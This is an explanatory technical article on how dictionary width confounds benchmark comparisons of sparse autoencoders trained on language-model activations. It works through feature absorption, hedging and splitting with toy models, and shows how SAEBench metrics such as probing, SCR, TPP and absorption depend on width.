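# Dictionary width as a confound in benchmark comparisons of sparse autoencoders

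## Sparse autoencoders, dictionary width and how benchmarks compare them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those activations into parts that a person can interpret. A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long vector of numbers at every layer, and a single coordinate rarely has a single meaning. The usual explanation is superposition. Networks represent more features than they have dimensions (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*), so the directions that stand for those features overlap. An SAE rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The dictionary's entries are called latents, and their number is the dictionary width.

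Researchers have proposed many SAE designs and rank them by their benchmark scores. Whatever the design, many of those scores also depend on the dictionary width chosen for training. A high score can therefore come from either the design or the width.

### What an SAE computes

Let $x$ be an activation vector with $d$ coordinates, and let $m$ be the dictionary width. The encoder turns $x$ into a list $z$ of $m$ numbers, and the decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of $x$:

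$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ makes the entries of $z$ nonnegative and sets most of them to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one latent, and the matching entry of $z$ is how much of that direction the sum includes. A latent therefore consists of a direction and a rule in the encoder that determines when it is active.

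In the original recipe $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second sums the values in $z$, so every active latent adds to the loss, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. Without this penalty, a ReLU encoder with $2d$ latents could reconstruct $x$ perfectly by splitting each coordinate into a positive part and a negative part, which would teach researchers nothing about the model. Training uses no labels, so researchers work out what a latent stands for afterwards, mostly by looking at the text that activates it.

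### Width, expansion factor, L0 and alive width

Widths are usually powers of two, and 4k, 16k and 65k are shorthand for 4,096, 16,384 and 65,536 latents. The expansion factor, $m/d$, is the width divided by the dimension of the activations. Activations in Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, have 2,304 dimensions, so these three widths give expansion factors of about 1.8, 7 and 28. The expansion factor for a given width varies between models. *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (Hatua, Cano and Subudhi, 2026) lists a 4k dictionary as having an expansion factor of 5.3 in GPT-2 Small and 2 in Llama 3.2 1B.

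Shi and colleagues stress that dictionary width is a hyperparameter, a number the experimenter picks before training. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, and the width does not estimate that number.

L0 is the average number of latents active per token, so a lower L0 means sparser activations. It can be set separately from width, so a 4k SAE and a 65k SAE can both use 40 latents per token. But at equal L0, the latents in a wider dictionary must be rarer on average, because the average latent is active on a fraction L0$/m$ of tokens, where $m$ is the width. At an L0 of 40, that fraction is about 1% for the 4k dictionary and 0.06% for the 65k one.

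In designs that control sparsity through a penalty, L0 is also a result of training rather than a direct setting, and it can change with width. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) re-measured publicly released SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and for Pythia-160M, a much smaller open model. The Pythia ReLU SAEs that they group at an L0 of roughly 160 have actual L0 values of 122 at a width of 4k, 164 at 16k and 192 at 65k. Comparing these SAEs by width therefore mixes the effect of width with the effect of sparsity.

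Some latents never fire, and researchers call them dead. A latent that is inactive on every token gets little or no training signal, so it tends to stay inactive. The alive width is the number of latents that do fire, and it can be far below the nominal width. Shi and colleagues cite a dictionary for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in which roughly 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. In practice, a latent counts as alive if it fires at least once on the evaluation text, so the count misses some latents that fire very rarely.

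### The main designs

Here, an SAE's architecture means everything about it except its size: the activation function, the loss and the structure. The ReLU SAE above is the baseline that the other designs are meant to improve on. It has a known flaw called shrinkage: the penalty falls when active latents take smaller values, so training biases those values downward even when the right latents are active.

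*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Gated SAE, which computes whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it is active, and applies the sparsity penalty only to the first computation. TopK drops the penalty and keeps the K largest latents on each token. BatchTopK keeps the largest latents across a batch of tokens, so K is an average per token and more latents can be active on a complicated token than on a simple one. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent and penalises the number of active latents directly. P-anneal keeps the ReLU network but shifts the penalty during training from a sum of latent values towards a count of active latents.

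The Matryoshka SAE needs more explanation, because width is part of its design. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, choose a series of nested sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n = m$ and require the first $m_i$ latents to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest. Apart from an auxiliary term, the loss is the sum of the separate errors:

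$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{m_i} \rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_{m_i}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m_i$ latents only. Their 65k dictionary for Gemma-2-2B has prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents, and then the whole. Suppose an early latent stands for punctuation marks. In an ordinary SAE that latent can go quiet on commas once a comma latent exists elsewhere, which saves one active latent. In a Matryoshka SAE the comma latent may lie outside the first prefix, and the reconstruction from that prefix gets worse if the general latent is missing.

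Bussmann and colleagues present the Matryoshka design as a response to a problem with wider dictionaries, which have room for more concepts but in which sparsity favours narrow latents over general ones. A fair test of the design therefore has to show at which widths it helps.

### SAEBench

Ranking these designs is difficult because there is no answer key. If the true features of a language model were known, one could check how many of them an SAE had found. Since they aren't, researchers use proxies, and the most common collection of proxies is SAEBench. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, describe a suite of eight metrics and more than 200 SAEs to try them on. The team included independent researchers and staff of Decode Research, University College London and Anthropic. They released a trial version in December 2024 and the full version in March 2025. The eight metrics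 are:

- Loss recovered: how much of the model's ability to predict the next token survives when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation.
- Automated interpretability: how well a language model can predict which passages activate a latent, given a short description of that latent.
- k-sparse probing: how well a classifier that sees only the k most relevant latents detects a labelled concept, such as the language of a text.
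- Feature absorption: how far a general latent ("starts with S") stays silent on words it should cover because a more specific latent has taken over its direction.
- RAVEL: whether editing latents can change one attribute of a thing and leave the others alone, for example moving Paris to Japan while its people go on speaking French.
- Unlearning: how far suppressing latents removes hazardous biology knowledge from the model without damage to other subjects.
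- Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR): whether switching off a fixed number of latents rids a classifier of a bias, such as treating every nurse as female.
- Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP): whether switching off the latents for one class harms the classifier for that class and spares the rest.

Karvonen and colleagues do not combine the eight metrics into one score because they think any weighting would be arbitrary. A design that "wins on SAEBench" usually wins on only some of the metrics.

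The accompanying SAEs matter at least as much as the metrics. The team trained the seven designs described above at widths of 4k, 16k and 65k on one layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, at six levels of sparsity. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), which evaluates all of them, counts 252 SAEs. Each was trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. A researcher with a new idea can train a handful of SAEs with the same recipe and compare them with the existing baselines, as Bussmann and colleagues did with Matryoshka.

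*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) calls SAEBench the "de-facto standard". Chanin describes a field that advances through small comparisons, in which someone changes a penalty or an activation function and shows a better proxy score, and later work builds on whichever variant won. An error in one comparison carries over into the work that follows. Chanin audits the metrics and concludes that nobody should use SCR or TPP to evaluate SAEs. But a sound metric can still produce a misleading ranking if the comparison handles dictionary width badly.

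Karvonen and colleagues recognized this danger for sparsity. Many of the scores correlate strongly with L0, so they advise anyone testing a new method to train SAEs at several L0 values between 20 and 200, alongside comparable baselines. Their guide for practitioners has no similar advice about width.

### Two ways that width confounds a comparison

A score can depend on width alone. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE of infinite width could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly with an L0 of 1. It would hold one latent for each activation that ever occurs. Its reconstruction score would be unbeatable, but it would explain nothing. Real dictionaries are far from this limit, but adding latents moves them closer to it, whatever the architecture. On some other metrics, extra latents lower the score.

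Now take two designs, A and B, and a metric on which higher is better. The scores in this table are invented.

| | 4k latents | 65k latents |
|---|---|---|
| Design A | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Design B | 0.57 | 0.54 |

A benchmark comparison can mislead when the two SAEs differ in width. Suppose the inventor of SAE A trains it at a width of 4k and compares it with SAE B, a public release at 65k. A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.54, and the inventor credits the whole lead of 0.06 to A. But B would have scored 0.57 at 4k, so half of the lead comes from B's larger width. If A had been trained at 65k and B at 4k, B would have led by 0.07.

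Estimating the effect of width and subtracting it doesn't give a unique correction, because the table supports two different estimates. One attributes half of A's 0.06 lead to width. The other uses the 0.10 that A loses between 4k and 65k, which is more than the whole lead because A trails B by 0.04 at 65k. The only clean comparison is between scores at the same width, within a single column of the table.

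Comparing the designs at matched width can still mislead, because the gap between them can depend on the width chosen. A wins by 0.03 at 4k, and B wins by 0.04 at 65k. Both comparisons are fair, but a paper that ran only one of them might well generalize its result wrongly to other widths. This is a width interaction, and it is also a reversal because the winner changes. If A had scored 0.55 at 65k, its lead would have shrunk from 0.03 to 0.01, which would be an interaction without a reversal.

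A statistician would probably keep the word "confounding" for comparisons with unmatched widths, and use "interaction" or "effect modification" when an architecture's advantage changes with width. Both problems do much the same harm, because the architecture gets credit for a result that depends on its width. A baseline of the same width addresses the first problem, but detecting an interaction requires training both architectures at two or more widths.

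Both problems arise easily in practice. Bussmann and colleagues note that the recommended approach, training SAEs of several sizes and evaluating each, is costly. Researchers who rely on public releases are also limited to the widths available. For example, the Matryoshka baseline available for *Shaped SAEs* (2026), which proposes another design, had 32k latents and an L0 of 40, so it appears only in the 32k comparisons and not in the main text. As for interactions, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues warn in the March 2025 update to the *SAEBench* project page that Matryoshka's gains are clearest at 65k and "may be diminished or non-existent at smaller scales".

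Real scores are noisy, unlike the invented ones. For probing with a single latent, Chanin estimates that two scores from single runs must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, so A's lead of 0.03 at 4k would be too small.

Because of dead latents, two SAEs with the same nominal width can have very different alive widths. Among SAEBench's 65k dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of about 20, Yin and colleagues found that 50.8% of latents were alive in the JumpReLU SAE and 87.3% in the TopK SAE, or roughly 33,000 and 57,000. At 4k the shares were 89.0% and 99.8%, so the two dictionaries were similar in size. If the gap in benchmark scores between JumpReLU and TopK is wider at 65k than at 4k, the difference in alive latents might be the reason.

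At high L0, nominal width can stop indicating how many latents are alive. The JumpReLU SAEs for Pythia-160M with an L0 of a little over 600 have 25.6%, 7.0% and 1.7% of their latents alive at widths of 4k, 16k and 65k, which is between about 1,050 and 1,150 live latents at each width.

In the trial release of SAEBench, the ReLU SAEs showed unusually little feature absorption, a favorable result that Karvonen and colleagues believe was due to a high percentage of dead latents. After the team adopted a better training method for them, the ReLU SAEs showed the most absorption of any design.

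## Why adding latents changes what is learned: theory and toy models

An SAE's training loss does not depend on whether a latent matches a concept a person would recognize. Training therefore moves towards the set of latents with the lowest loss at the chosen width, and the best set of 4,096 latents may not be contained in the best set of 65,536.

### Where an extra latent goes

In the simplest theory, a wider dictionary contains every feature in a narrower one, plus some rarer features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as allocating latents to features. Suppose each latent represents one feature, and a feature is either present or absent. A feature without a latent adds 1 to the loss whenever it occurs. One latent cuts this to $\lambda$, the penalty for an active latent, and a second latent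 for the same feature does not reduce the loss further. With $N$ latents, the loss is therefore lowest when each of the $N$ most common features has one.

Some features may be continuous, though, and a continuous feature can use up many latents. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling as more latents divided the circle into shorter arcs. Dozens of latents fitted on one circle before the gains ran out. In their general model, the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a feature with $n$ latents is $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of features that receive any latent grows only as

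$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, doubling the width adds about 78% more features. A single continuous feature can sharply limit how many features an SAE finds. In one simulation, the most common feature was continuous and all the others were discrete, and an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. It is unknown whether real SAEs behave like this. When the toy data also varied in distance from the center, the loss levelled off early and the latents did not divide up the shape.

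The allocation model also leaves out features that imply one another or tend to occur together, and width matters most for these features.

### Splitting and its limit

In a well-known case of feature splitting, a small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, and a larger SAE had separate latents for digits, letters and ASCII characters in base64. Dorrell (2026) argues in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that the training objective produces such splits by itself, so they are not evidence that the language model lacks the general concept.

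When there are latents to spare, giving a combination of directions its own latent lowers the loss, because one latent in the right direction always incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two latents in different directions. Suppose an activation consists of 3 units along one latent's direction and 4 units along another's, with the two directions at right angles and all decoder columns of length 1. The sparsity penalty is proportional to 3 + 4 = 7. A single latent pointing along the activation reconstructs it just as well with a value of 5, by Pythagoras' theorem, so the penalty falls from 7 to 5 in the same units.

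Dorrell shows that with unlimited width, one latent per datapoint is an optimal solution. Datapoints that lie in the same direction from the decoder bias can share a latent, and points very close to the bias need none. When the penalty is small, the objective therefore leads to the infinitely wide SAE that Karvonen and colleagues describe, which reconstructs everything without explaining anything.

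Splitting can happen without a hierarchy of concepts. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a "red triangle" latent that replaces separate latents for "red" and "triangle", with the same reconstruction and a lower L0. An SAE that represents ten colors and ten shapes separately needs 20 latents, with two active at a time. Giving each combination its own latent takes 100, with one active at a time. The second solution has a lower loss, but only a dictionary with at least 100 latents can use it.

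### Absorption, worked with numbers

In feature absorption, the general latent remains but fails to fire on some inputs it should cover, which is harder to notice than its disappearance in the earlier examples. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) identified the problem with a spelling example.

Let $p$ and $c$ be orthogonal unit vectors, where $p$ is the direction for "starts with S" and $c$ is the direction for whatever is particular to the word "short". An ordinary S-token has the activation $p$, while "short" has $p + c$. The obvious dictionary has one latent for $p$ and one for $c$, and both are active on "short". If we change the second latent's direction to $p + c$ and adjust the encoder so that the first latent stays off when the second is on, the dictionary still reconstructs "short" exactly, but with one active latent instead of two.

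The saving comes with a loss of recall, the share of S-tokens on which the S latent is active. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 S-tokens, some of which are words with their own latent.

| S-tokens with a specific latent | Activations without absorption | Activations with absorption | Recall of the S latent after absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 5% | 1,050 | 1,000 | 95% |
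| 30% | 1,300 | 1,000 | 70% |

In each row the two solutions reconstruct the tokens equally well, and the dictionary's width determines which row applies. A narrow dictionary has latents for only a few individual words, and a wider one has latents for many more. As width grows, the saving therefore grows and the loss improves, even though recall falls.

Chanin and colleagues prove a more general version. They let a number $\delta$ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), with $p - \delta c$ as the encoder direction of the S latent and $c + \delta p$ as the decoder direction of the "short" latent. On "short", the S latent has the value $1 - \delta$ and the other has the value 1, so the reconstruction is

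$$(1-\delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c$$

whatever $\delta$ is. If "short" makes up a fraction $q$ of all tokens and the other S-tokens a fraction $r$, the average sparsity cost is $q(2-\delta) + r$. This falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, so full absorption is cheapest. The proof lets the decoder direction grow longer than 1. If its length must stay at 1, the merged latent needs a value of $\sqrt{2}$, and the cost on "short" falls from 2 to about 1.41 instead of to 1. Absorption still pays.

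The proof compares only solutions of this one form, so it does not show whether training would find them. In a toy experiment, it did. The data had four features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space, and the SAE had four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned each one perfectly. When a specific feature could occur only together with a general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one but still learned the two unrelated features perfectly. The SAE had no more latents than there were true features, so absorption does not require surplus latents, only a latent for the specific feature.

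Dorrell reaches a similar result without assuming a form for the solution. If "labrador" is never active without "dog", a dictionary with one latent for all dogs and another for labradors is not even a local optimum of the L1 objective, unless the two latents' directions coincide. Stable solutions replace the hierarchy with mutually exclusive categories. Splitting uses one latent per breed, while absorption uses latents for some breeds and one more for dogs of any other breed.

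Real activations vary in strength, and related features do not always occur together. Chanin and colleagues tested both conditions. When the strength of the general feature varied, its latent still activated weakly alongside the specific latent, but not at all when the general feature was weaker than usual. Absorption was also partial when the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time.

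They also found the full effect in a language model, using a layer 3 SAE with 16k latents and an L0 of 59 from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. One latent detects words that start with S fairly well but does not activate on "short", where a latent for that word activates instead. The "short" latent's direction is only about a fifth as similar to "starts with S" as the S latent's direction is, but the "short" latent is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount. Removing the S component from the "short" latent eliminated most of that latent's effect on the model's spelling answer. Across Gemma Scope, absorption is more common in wider and sparser SAEs.

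### What changes when K is fixed

In a TopK SAE, the gain from absorption appears as better reconstruction at the same L0, because K fixes the number of active latents and there is no sparsity penalty to reduce. Two separate latents for "short" use two of the K slots, while a merged latent uses one and frees the other for some other part of the activation. Matching two designs on L0 therefore does not remove the effect from a comparison, and the SAE with more absorption may well have the better reconstruction score.

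Absorption in a TopK SAE frees a slot, which is useful only if something is left to reconstruct. The pressure to absorb therefore depends on how K compares with the number of features present. In a BatchTopK SAE, a slot freed on one token can also go to another token in the same batch.

Chanin and colleagues demonstrated this with a BatchTopK SAE trained on 12 features. Ten occur independently, each on 15% of inputs. A general feature occurs on 40% of inputs, and a specific feature occurs on 60% of the inputs that contain the general one. An average input therefore has 1.5 + 0.4 + 0.24 = 2.14 active features. The text gives K as 2, slightly below this average. (A figure caption gives K as 12, which would impose no sparsity.) With full absorption, the general latent is off whenever the specific one is on, so the average number of active latents falls to 1.9, which is below K. The trained SAE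 showed a clear absorption pattern.

The example also suggests why it matters how K changes with width. If K stays the same while the dictionary grows, the SAE has latents for more of the features in each activation but can still use only K latents at a time.

### Hedging, the fault of narrow dictionaries

If extra latents cause absorption, a smaller dictionary may reduce it, but narrow SAEs have a different fault. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when two features are correlated and only one has a latent, that latent mixes in part of the other feature. The paper calls this hedging and attributes it to the reconstruction error rather than the sparsity penalty.

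Their smallest toy model has two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, at right angles, and an SAE with a single latent. In every version $f_1$ occurs on 25% of inputs, and only its relationship to $f_2$ changes. The table shows what the latent learns and what happens when the SAE has two latents.

| Relationship | $f_2$ when $f_1$ is present | $f_2$ when $f_1$ is absent | One latent | Two latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
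| Independent | 20% | 20% | $f_1$ alone | not reported |
| $f_2$ only with $f_1$ | 20% | 0% | $f_1$ plus some $f_2$ | absorption |
| Positive correlation | 20% | 10% | $f_1$ plus some $f_2$, if the penalty is weak | both features, cleanly |
| Negative correlation | 10% | 20% | $f_1$ minus some $f_2$ | both features, cleanly |

A short calculation explains the mixing in the strict hierarchy. Ignore the biases and the penalty, and let the encoder and decoder use the same direction. In this version, 20% of inputs are $f_1$ and 5% are $f_1 + f_2$. A latent that points exactly along $f_1$ reconstructs the first group perfectly and has a squared error of 1 on the second, for an average of 0.050. Now tilt the latent by an angle $\theta$ towards $f_2$. The average error is smallest when

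$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2 \times 0.05}{0.20} = 0.5$$

which makes the $f_2$ component about 24% as large as the $f_1$ component. The tilted latent has a small error of 0.05 on the common inputs, but its error on the rarer ones falls from 1 to 0.55, and the average drops to 0.038. In the trained SAE, Chanin and colleagues found an $f_2$ component about a quarter as large as the $f_1$ component, close to this prediction.

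A stronger sparsity penalty does not help here. Since $f_2$ occurs only with $f_1$, the mixed latent is active on exactly the same inputs as a clean one. A stronger penalty does not help with negative correlation either, because subtracting $f_2$ never makes the latent active more often. But with positive correlation, the mixed latent also activates when $f_2$ occurs alone. A strong penalty prevents those extra activations, so the SAE learns the clean feature.

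With two latents, the SAE recovers both correlated features even under the weak penalty that had allowed hedging. One latent per feature reconstructs every input exactly, so mixing features no longer reduces the error. Full absorption does not occur either, because $f_2$ often appears without $f_1$ (60% of the time when the correlation is positive). A merged latent for $f_1 + f_2$ would reconstruct those inputs incorrectly, and the SAE could not correct the error by subtracting $f_1$ because latents cannot be negative. In the strict hierarchy, $f_2$ never appears without $f_1$, so a merged latent causes no such errors, and adding a second latent replaces hedging with absorption.

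### No neutral width

The strict hierarchy is the most troubling case for comparing SAEs at a "correct" width, because the general latent doesn't match the general feature at any width. The SAE shows hedging with one latent and absorption with two.

A large dictionary probably has both absorption and hedging. It has latents for some specific words and contexts, and these can absorb general features. It lacks latents for many rarer words and contexts, and parts of those features leak into related latents. Widening the dictionary gives some of these rarer features their own latents, which can then absorb general features too. In SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B at widths from 128 to 65,536, Chanin and colleagues found far more hedging at 4,096 latents and below, but some remained at the largest width.

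The nested prefixes of Matryoshka SAEs discourage absorption, but a small prefix is in effect a narrow SAE and therefore hedges. Hedging adds part of a specific feature to the encoder of a general latent, while absorption subtracts it, so *Feature Hedging* weights the loss of the inner prefix to make the two cancel. In a toy model with one general feature and three equally common specific features, a weight of 0.25 gave a nearly perfect SAE. When the specific features differed in frequency, no single weight worked for all of them, and the general latent showed hedging with the most common feature and absorption with the rarest.

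An architecture can therefore change the balance between the two faults, which also depends on width. This is one way that architecture and width can interact. A design that reduces absorption can improve a wide dictionary more than a narrow one, because absorption is worse in wide dictionaries.

### Whether splitting levels off

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) suggest that larger dictionaries might keep finding more features without end, just as a coastline measures longer with a shorter ruler. They tested this on a small network with 64 hidden neurons. Each input contained 12 bits in three groups of four, plus a signal that selected one group, and the network had to report whether the number of ones in that group was odd or even. This task, known as sparse parity, limits how many meaningful features the network could need. They trained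 SAEs with 32 to 1,024 latents (0.5 to 16 times the number of neurons) at four strengths of the sparsity penalty.

With a penalty coefficient of 0.1 or more, the feature count levelled off as the dictionaries grew. At 0.01 it kept rising over the whole range of widths, which Bereska and colleagues attribute to splitting. At 10, the penalty suppressed the features entirely. This pattern is consistent with Dorrell's result for L1 dictionaries that an extra latent can lower the loss only while some activation has a reconstruction error greater than the penalty coefficient $\lambda$. With a stronger penalty, extra latents stop lowering the loss at a smaller width.

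The feature count is not a tally of latents. Bereska and colleagues calculate each latent's share $s_i$ of the total activation and define

$$F = \exp\left(-\sum_i s_i \ln s_i\right)$$

Four latents with equal shares give a count of 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, the count is about 1.2. New latents that are rarely active therefore hardly affect the count, so it can stay level even if the latents are still changing. The SAEs also used the same weights for the encoder and the decoder. Absorption makes the two sets of weights differ, and Bereska and colleagues note that tying them can prevent absorption, so the study is better evidence about splitting than about absorption.

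Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic about large dictionaries. They assume that activations are sums of a fixed set of features. They prove that a dictionary with $m$ latents and a suitable number of active latents recovers each feature that is frequent enough relative to the combined frequency of all features beyond the $m$ most common. Increasing $m$ lowers that combined frequency, so the dictionary recovers more features. A version for hierarchies predicts that a large enough SAE will have latents that track both the general and the specific features.

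Different assumptions explain the apparent contradiction with the absorption results. In the toy models of absorption, the general and specific features are usually equally strong, so the SAE can subtract one from the other and leave exactly zero. Peng and colleagues allow the specific feature to be stronger, in which case the subtraction would require a negative value. They also let the SAE use as many active latents as the true description needs, so it gains nothing by using fewer.

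They tested the theory on TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the directions in the 4k dictionaries had a close match in every larger dictionary, so most latents did not vanish as width grew. Some of the others became narrower, as happened with the letter "a". In the SAE with 512 latents, one latent was active on 88% to 100% of the test items beginning with each of "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". At 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent still covered every "ah" item but only 24% to 39% of the other three groups, which now had their own latents. The directions of those new latents included part of the general "a" direction, as absorption predicts. The general feature returned at much larger widths.

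Peng and colleagues had raised K from 32 in the smallest dictionaries to 128 in the largest. When they used the larger K for the small dictionaries too, the dip disappeared. They suggest that splitting may result mostly from allowing too few active latents. If so, some apparent effects of width depend on how the experimenter sets K, and two studies that set K differently as they widen their dictionaries could reach different conclusions about the same architecture.

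### What toy models cannot show

Most of these toy models have two to 12 features, all at right angles, in spaces with more dimensions than features. They therefore have no superposition, which SAEs are supposed to undo. The mechanisms are easy to see without that interference, but a language model's features overlap, vary in strength and belong to many hierarchies at once.

The theory has some support from real SAEs. Dorrell checked a public SAE for GPT-2 Small against his necessary conditions for an optimal dictionary and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents on text like its training data. Violations appeared when he applied the SAE to French, German or computer code, and tended to involve one latent that was active whenever another was. But meeting these conditions does not prove that an SAE is optimal, and the theory covers an idealized L1 objective rather than the encoders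 that benchmarks compare.

The experimenter who builds a toy model also knows how many features it has, and so can tell that an SAE with one latent is too narrow and an SAE with two is wide enough. Nobody can do this for Gemma-2-2B. A dictionary of 16k latents may be too narrow to represent most of the model's features and still wide enough for many features to be absorbed. The amount of hedging and absorption depends on feature frequencies and correlations that nobody has measured. One can predict from the toy models that going from 16k to 65k latents should reduce hedging and increase absorption, but not which change will affect a given benchmark score more, or whether the answer will be the same for two architectures.

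## How the number of latents enters each score, and what untrained dictionaries score

Most SAEBench metrics use a fixed number of latents, whether the dictionary has 4,096 or 65,536: one for the headline probing score, 20 for SCR and TPP, up to 10 for absorption, and a sample of 1,000 for automated interpretability. Two dictionaries that hold the same information about a concept can therefore get different scores, because the wider one spreads that information over more latents than the metric uses. The formulas and settings below come from Karvonen and colleagues, and the worked examples apply those settings to invented dictionaries.

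### k-sparse probing

The probing metric consists of 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, such as whether a biography describes a nurse. Each task has three steps:

1. Run 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, each cut to 128 tokens, through the model and the SAE, and average each latent's activation over each text.
2. Choose the k latents whose averages differ most between the positive and negative training texts.
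3. Train a logistic regression on those k latents and measure its accuracy on the test texts.

SAEBench uses k values of 1, 2 and 5, and its main results use 1.

Suppose half the texts contain a concept, and a dictionary splits the concept evenly over $s$ latents that never fire on the same text. Each latent is active on a fraction $1/s$ of the positive texts and on no negative ones. A classifier that sees $k$ of them gets every negative text right and a fraction $k/s$ of the positive ones (or all of them, if $k \ge s$), so its accuracy is

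$$0.5 + 0.5\,\min(1,\ k/s)$$

| Latents sharing the concept | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 1.0 |

If widening a dictionary replaces one "nurse" latent with four, the score at k = 1 falls from 1.0 to 0.625, although the four latents together identify nurses just as well. The actual drop is probably smaller, because several related latents can fire within the same text and averaging includes all of them.

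Width can also help. A wider dictionary may have a latent for a concept that the narrower one lacked, which is a real improvement. It also has more candidates in step 2, so one is more likely to fit the training texts by luck, but held-out testing removes most of the benefit of a lucky choice. For example, if a latent is unrelated to the concept and fires on a random half of 4,000 training texts, its accuracy varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.008. The best of $m$ such latents reaches at most about $0.5 + 0.008\sqrt{2 \ln m}$ on average, which is 0.532 for 4,096 latents and 0.537 for 65,536. On the test texts, the expected accuracy of both selected latents is 0.5.

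Held-out testing does not remove correlations that are real but incidental. French and English texts produce different activations, so even a random direction will separate them slightly, including on new texts. The best of 65,536 random directions should separate them a little better than the best of 4,096. Scoring untrained dictionaries shows how much this matters.

### SCR and TPP

For SCR, the benchmark trains a classifier on biased data, for example biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse is female. It then switches off the 20 latents most closely tied to gender and tests the classifier's accuracy at telling professors from nurses on balanced data. The score is

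$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{a_1 - a_0}{a^* - a_0}$$

Here $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the classifier's accuracy before and after the benchmark switches off the latents, and $a^*$ is the accuracy of a second classifier trained directly on profession. If $a_0$, $a_1$ and $a^*$ are 0.65, 0.80 and 0.95, the score is 0.5.

TPP trains one classifier per class, such as dentist or attorney. Let $D_{i,j}$ be the accuracy that the classifier for class $j$ loses when the benchmark switches off the latents chosen for class $i$. Then

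$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname{mean}_{i=j} D_{i,j} - \operatorname{mean}_{i \neq j} D_{i,j}$$

(The published formula has the signs reversed, which would make good scores negative.)

A budget of 20 latents is 0.49% of a 4k dictionary and 0.03% of a 65k one. Switching off the same share of the 65k dictionary would take 320 latents. Karvonen and colleagues consider this smaller share, alongside feature splitting, as a possible reason SCR scores fall with width. But the share has no effect by itself. If a dictionary has one clean latent for gender, switching off that latent is enough at any width. The budget matters when the concept has more latents than the budget covers. If a narrow dictionary spreads gender evenly over 10 latents and a wide one over 40, switching off 20 removes the whole signal from the first and half of it from the second.

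Karvonen and colleagues also tried budgets of 5, 10, 50, 100 and 500 latents to see how much the results depend on using 20. Among the 65k SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, the relative differences between architectures were stable from 5 to 50 latents but no longer held at 500. This suggests that the ranking at 65k does not depend on the exact budget between 5 and 50. It does not show whether the same budget is fair to SAEs of different widths.

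The treatment of reconstruction error can also favor wide dictionaries. After switching off the chosen latents, the benchmark usually adds back the SAE's original reconstruction error, so that only those latents change. Any information about gender in that error therefore survives. A narrow dictionary generally has a larger error, so it may leave more of this information where switching off latents can't remove it.

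### Feature absorption

The absorption metric starts with a linear classifier for each first letter, trained on the model's activations. The classifier's direction $p$ serves as the true direction for a feature such as "starts with S". The benchmark then selects the SAE's main latents for that letter. The best single latent always counts. Further latents, up to a total of 10, count only if adding each one raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. (F1 combines precision, the share of detections that are correct, with recall, and runs from 0 to 1.) Allowing extra latents accounts for feature splitting. Chanin and colleagues, who introduced this rule, found separate latents for lowercase "l" and uppercase "L" in one Gemma Scope SAE, and did not consider such a split harmful.

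On each test token, an active latent contributes $a_i\,d_i \cdot p$ to the letter direction, where $a_i$ is its activation and $d_i$ its decoder direction. Let $M$ be the total contribution of the main latents and $B$ that of all other latents with a positive contribution. If $M$ is smaller than the letter component of the model's own activation, the token's absorption score is

$$\frac{B}{B + M}$$

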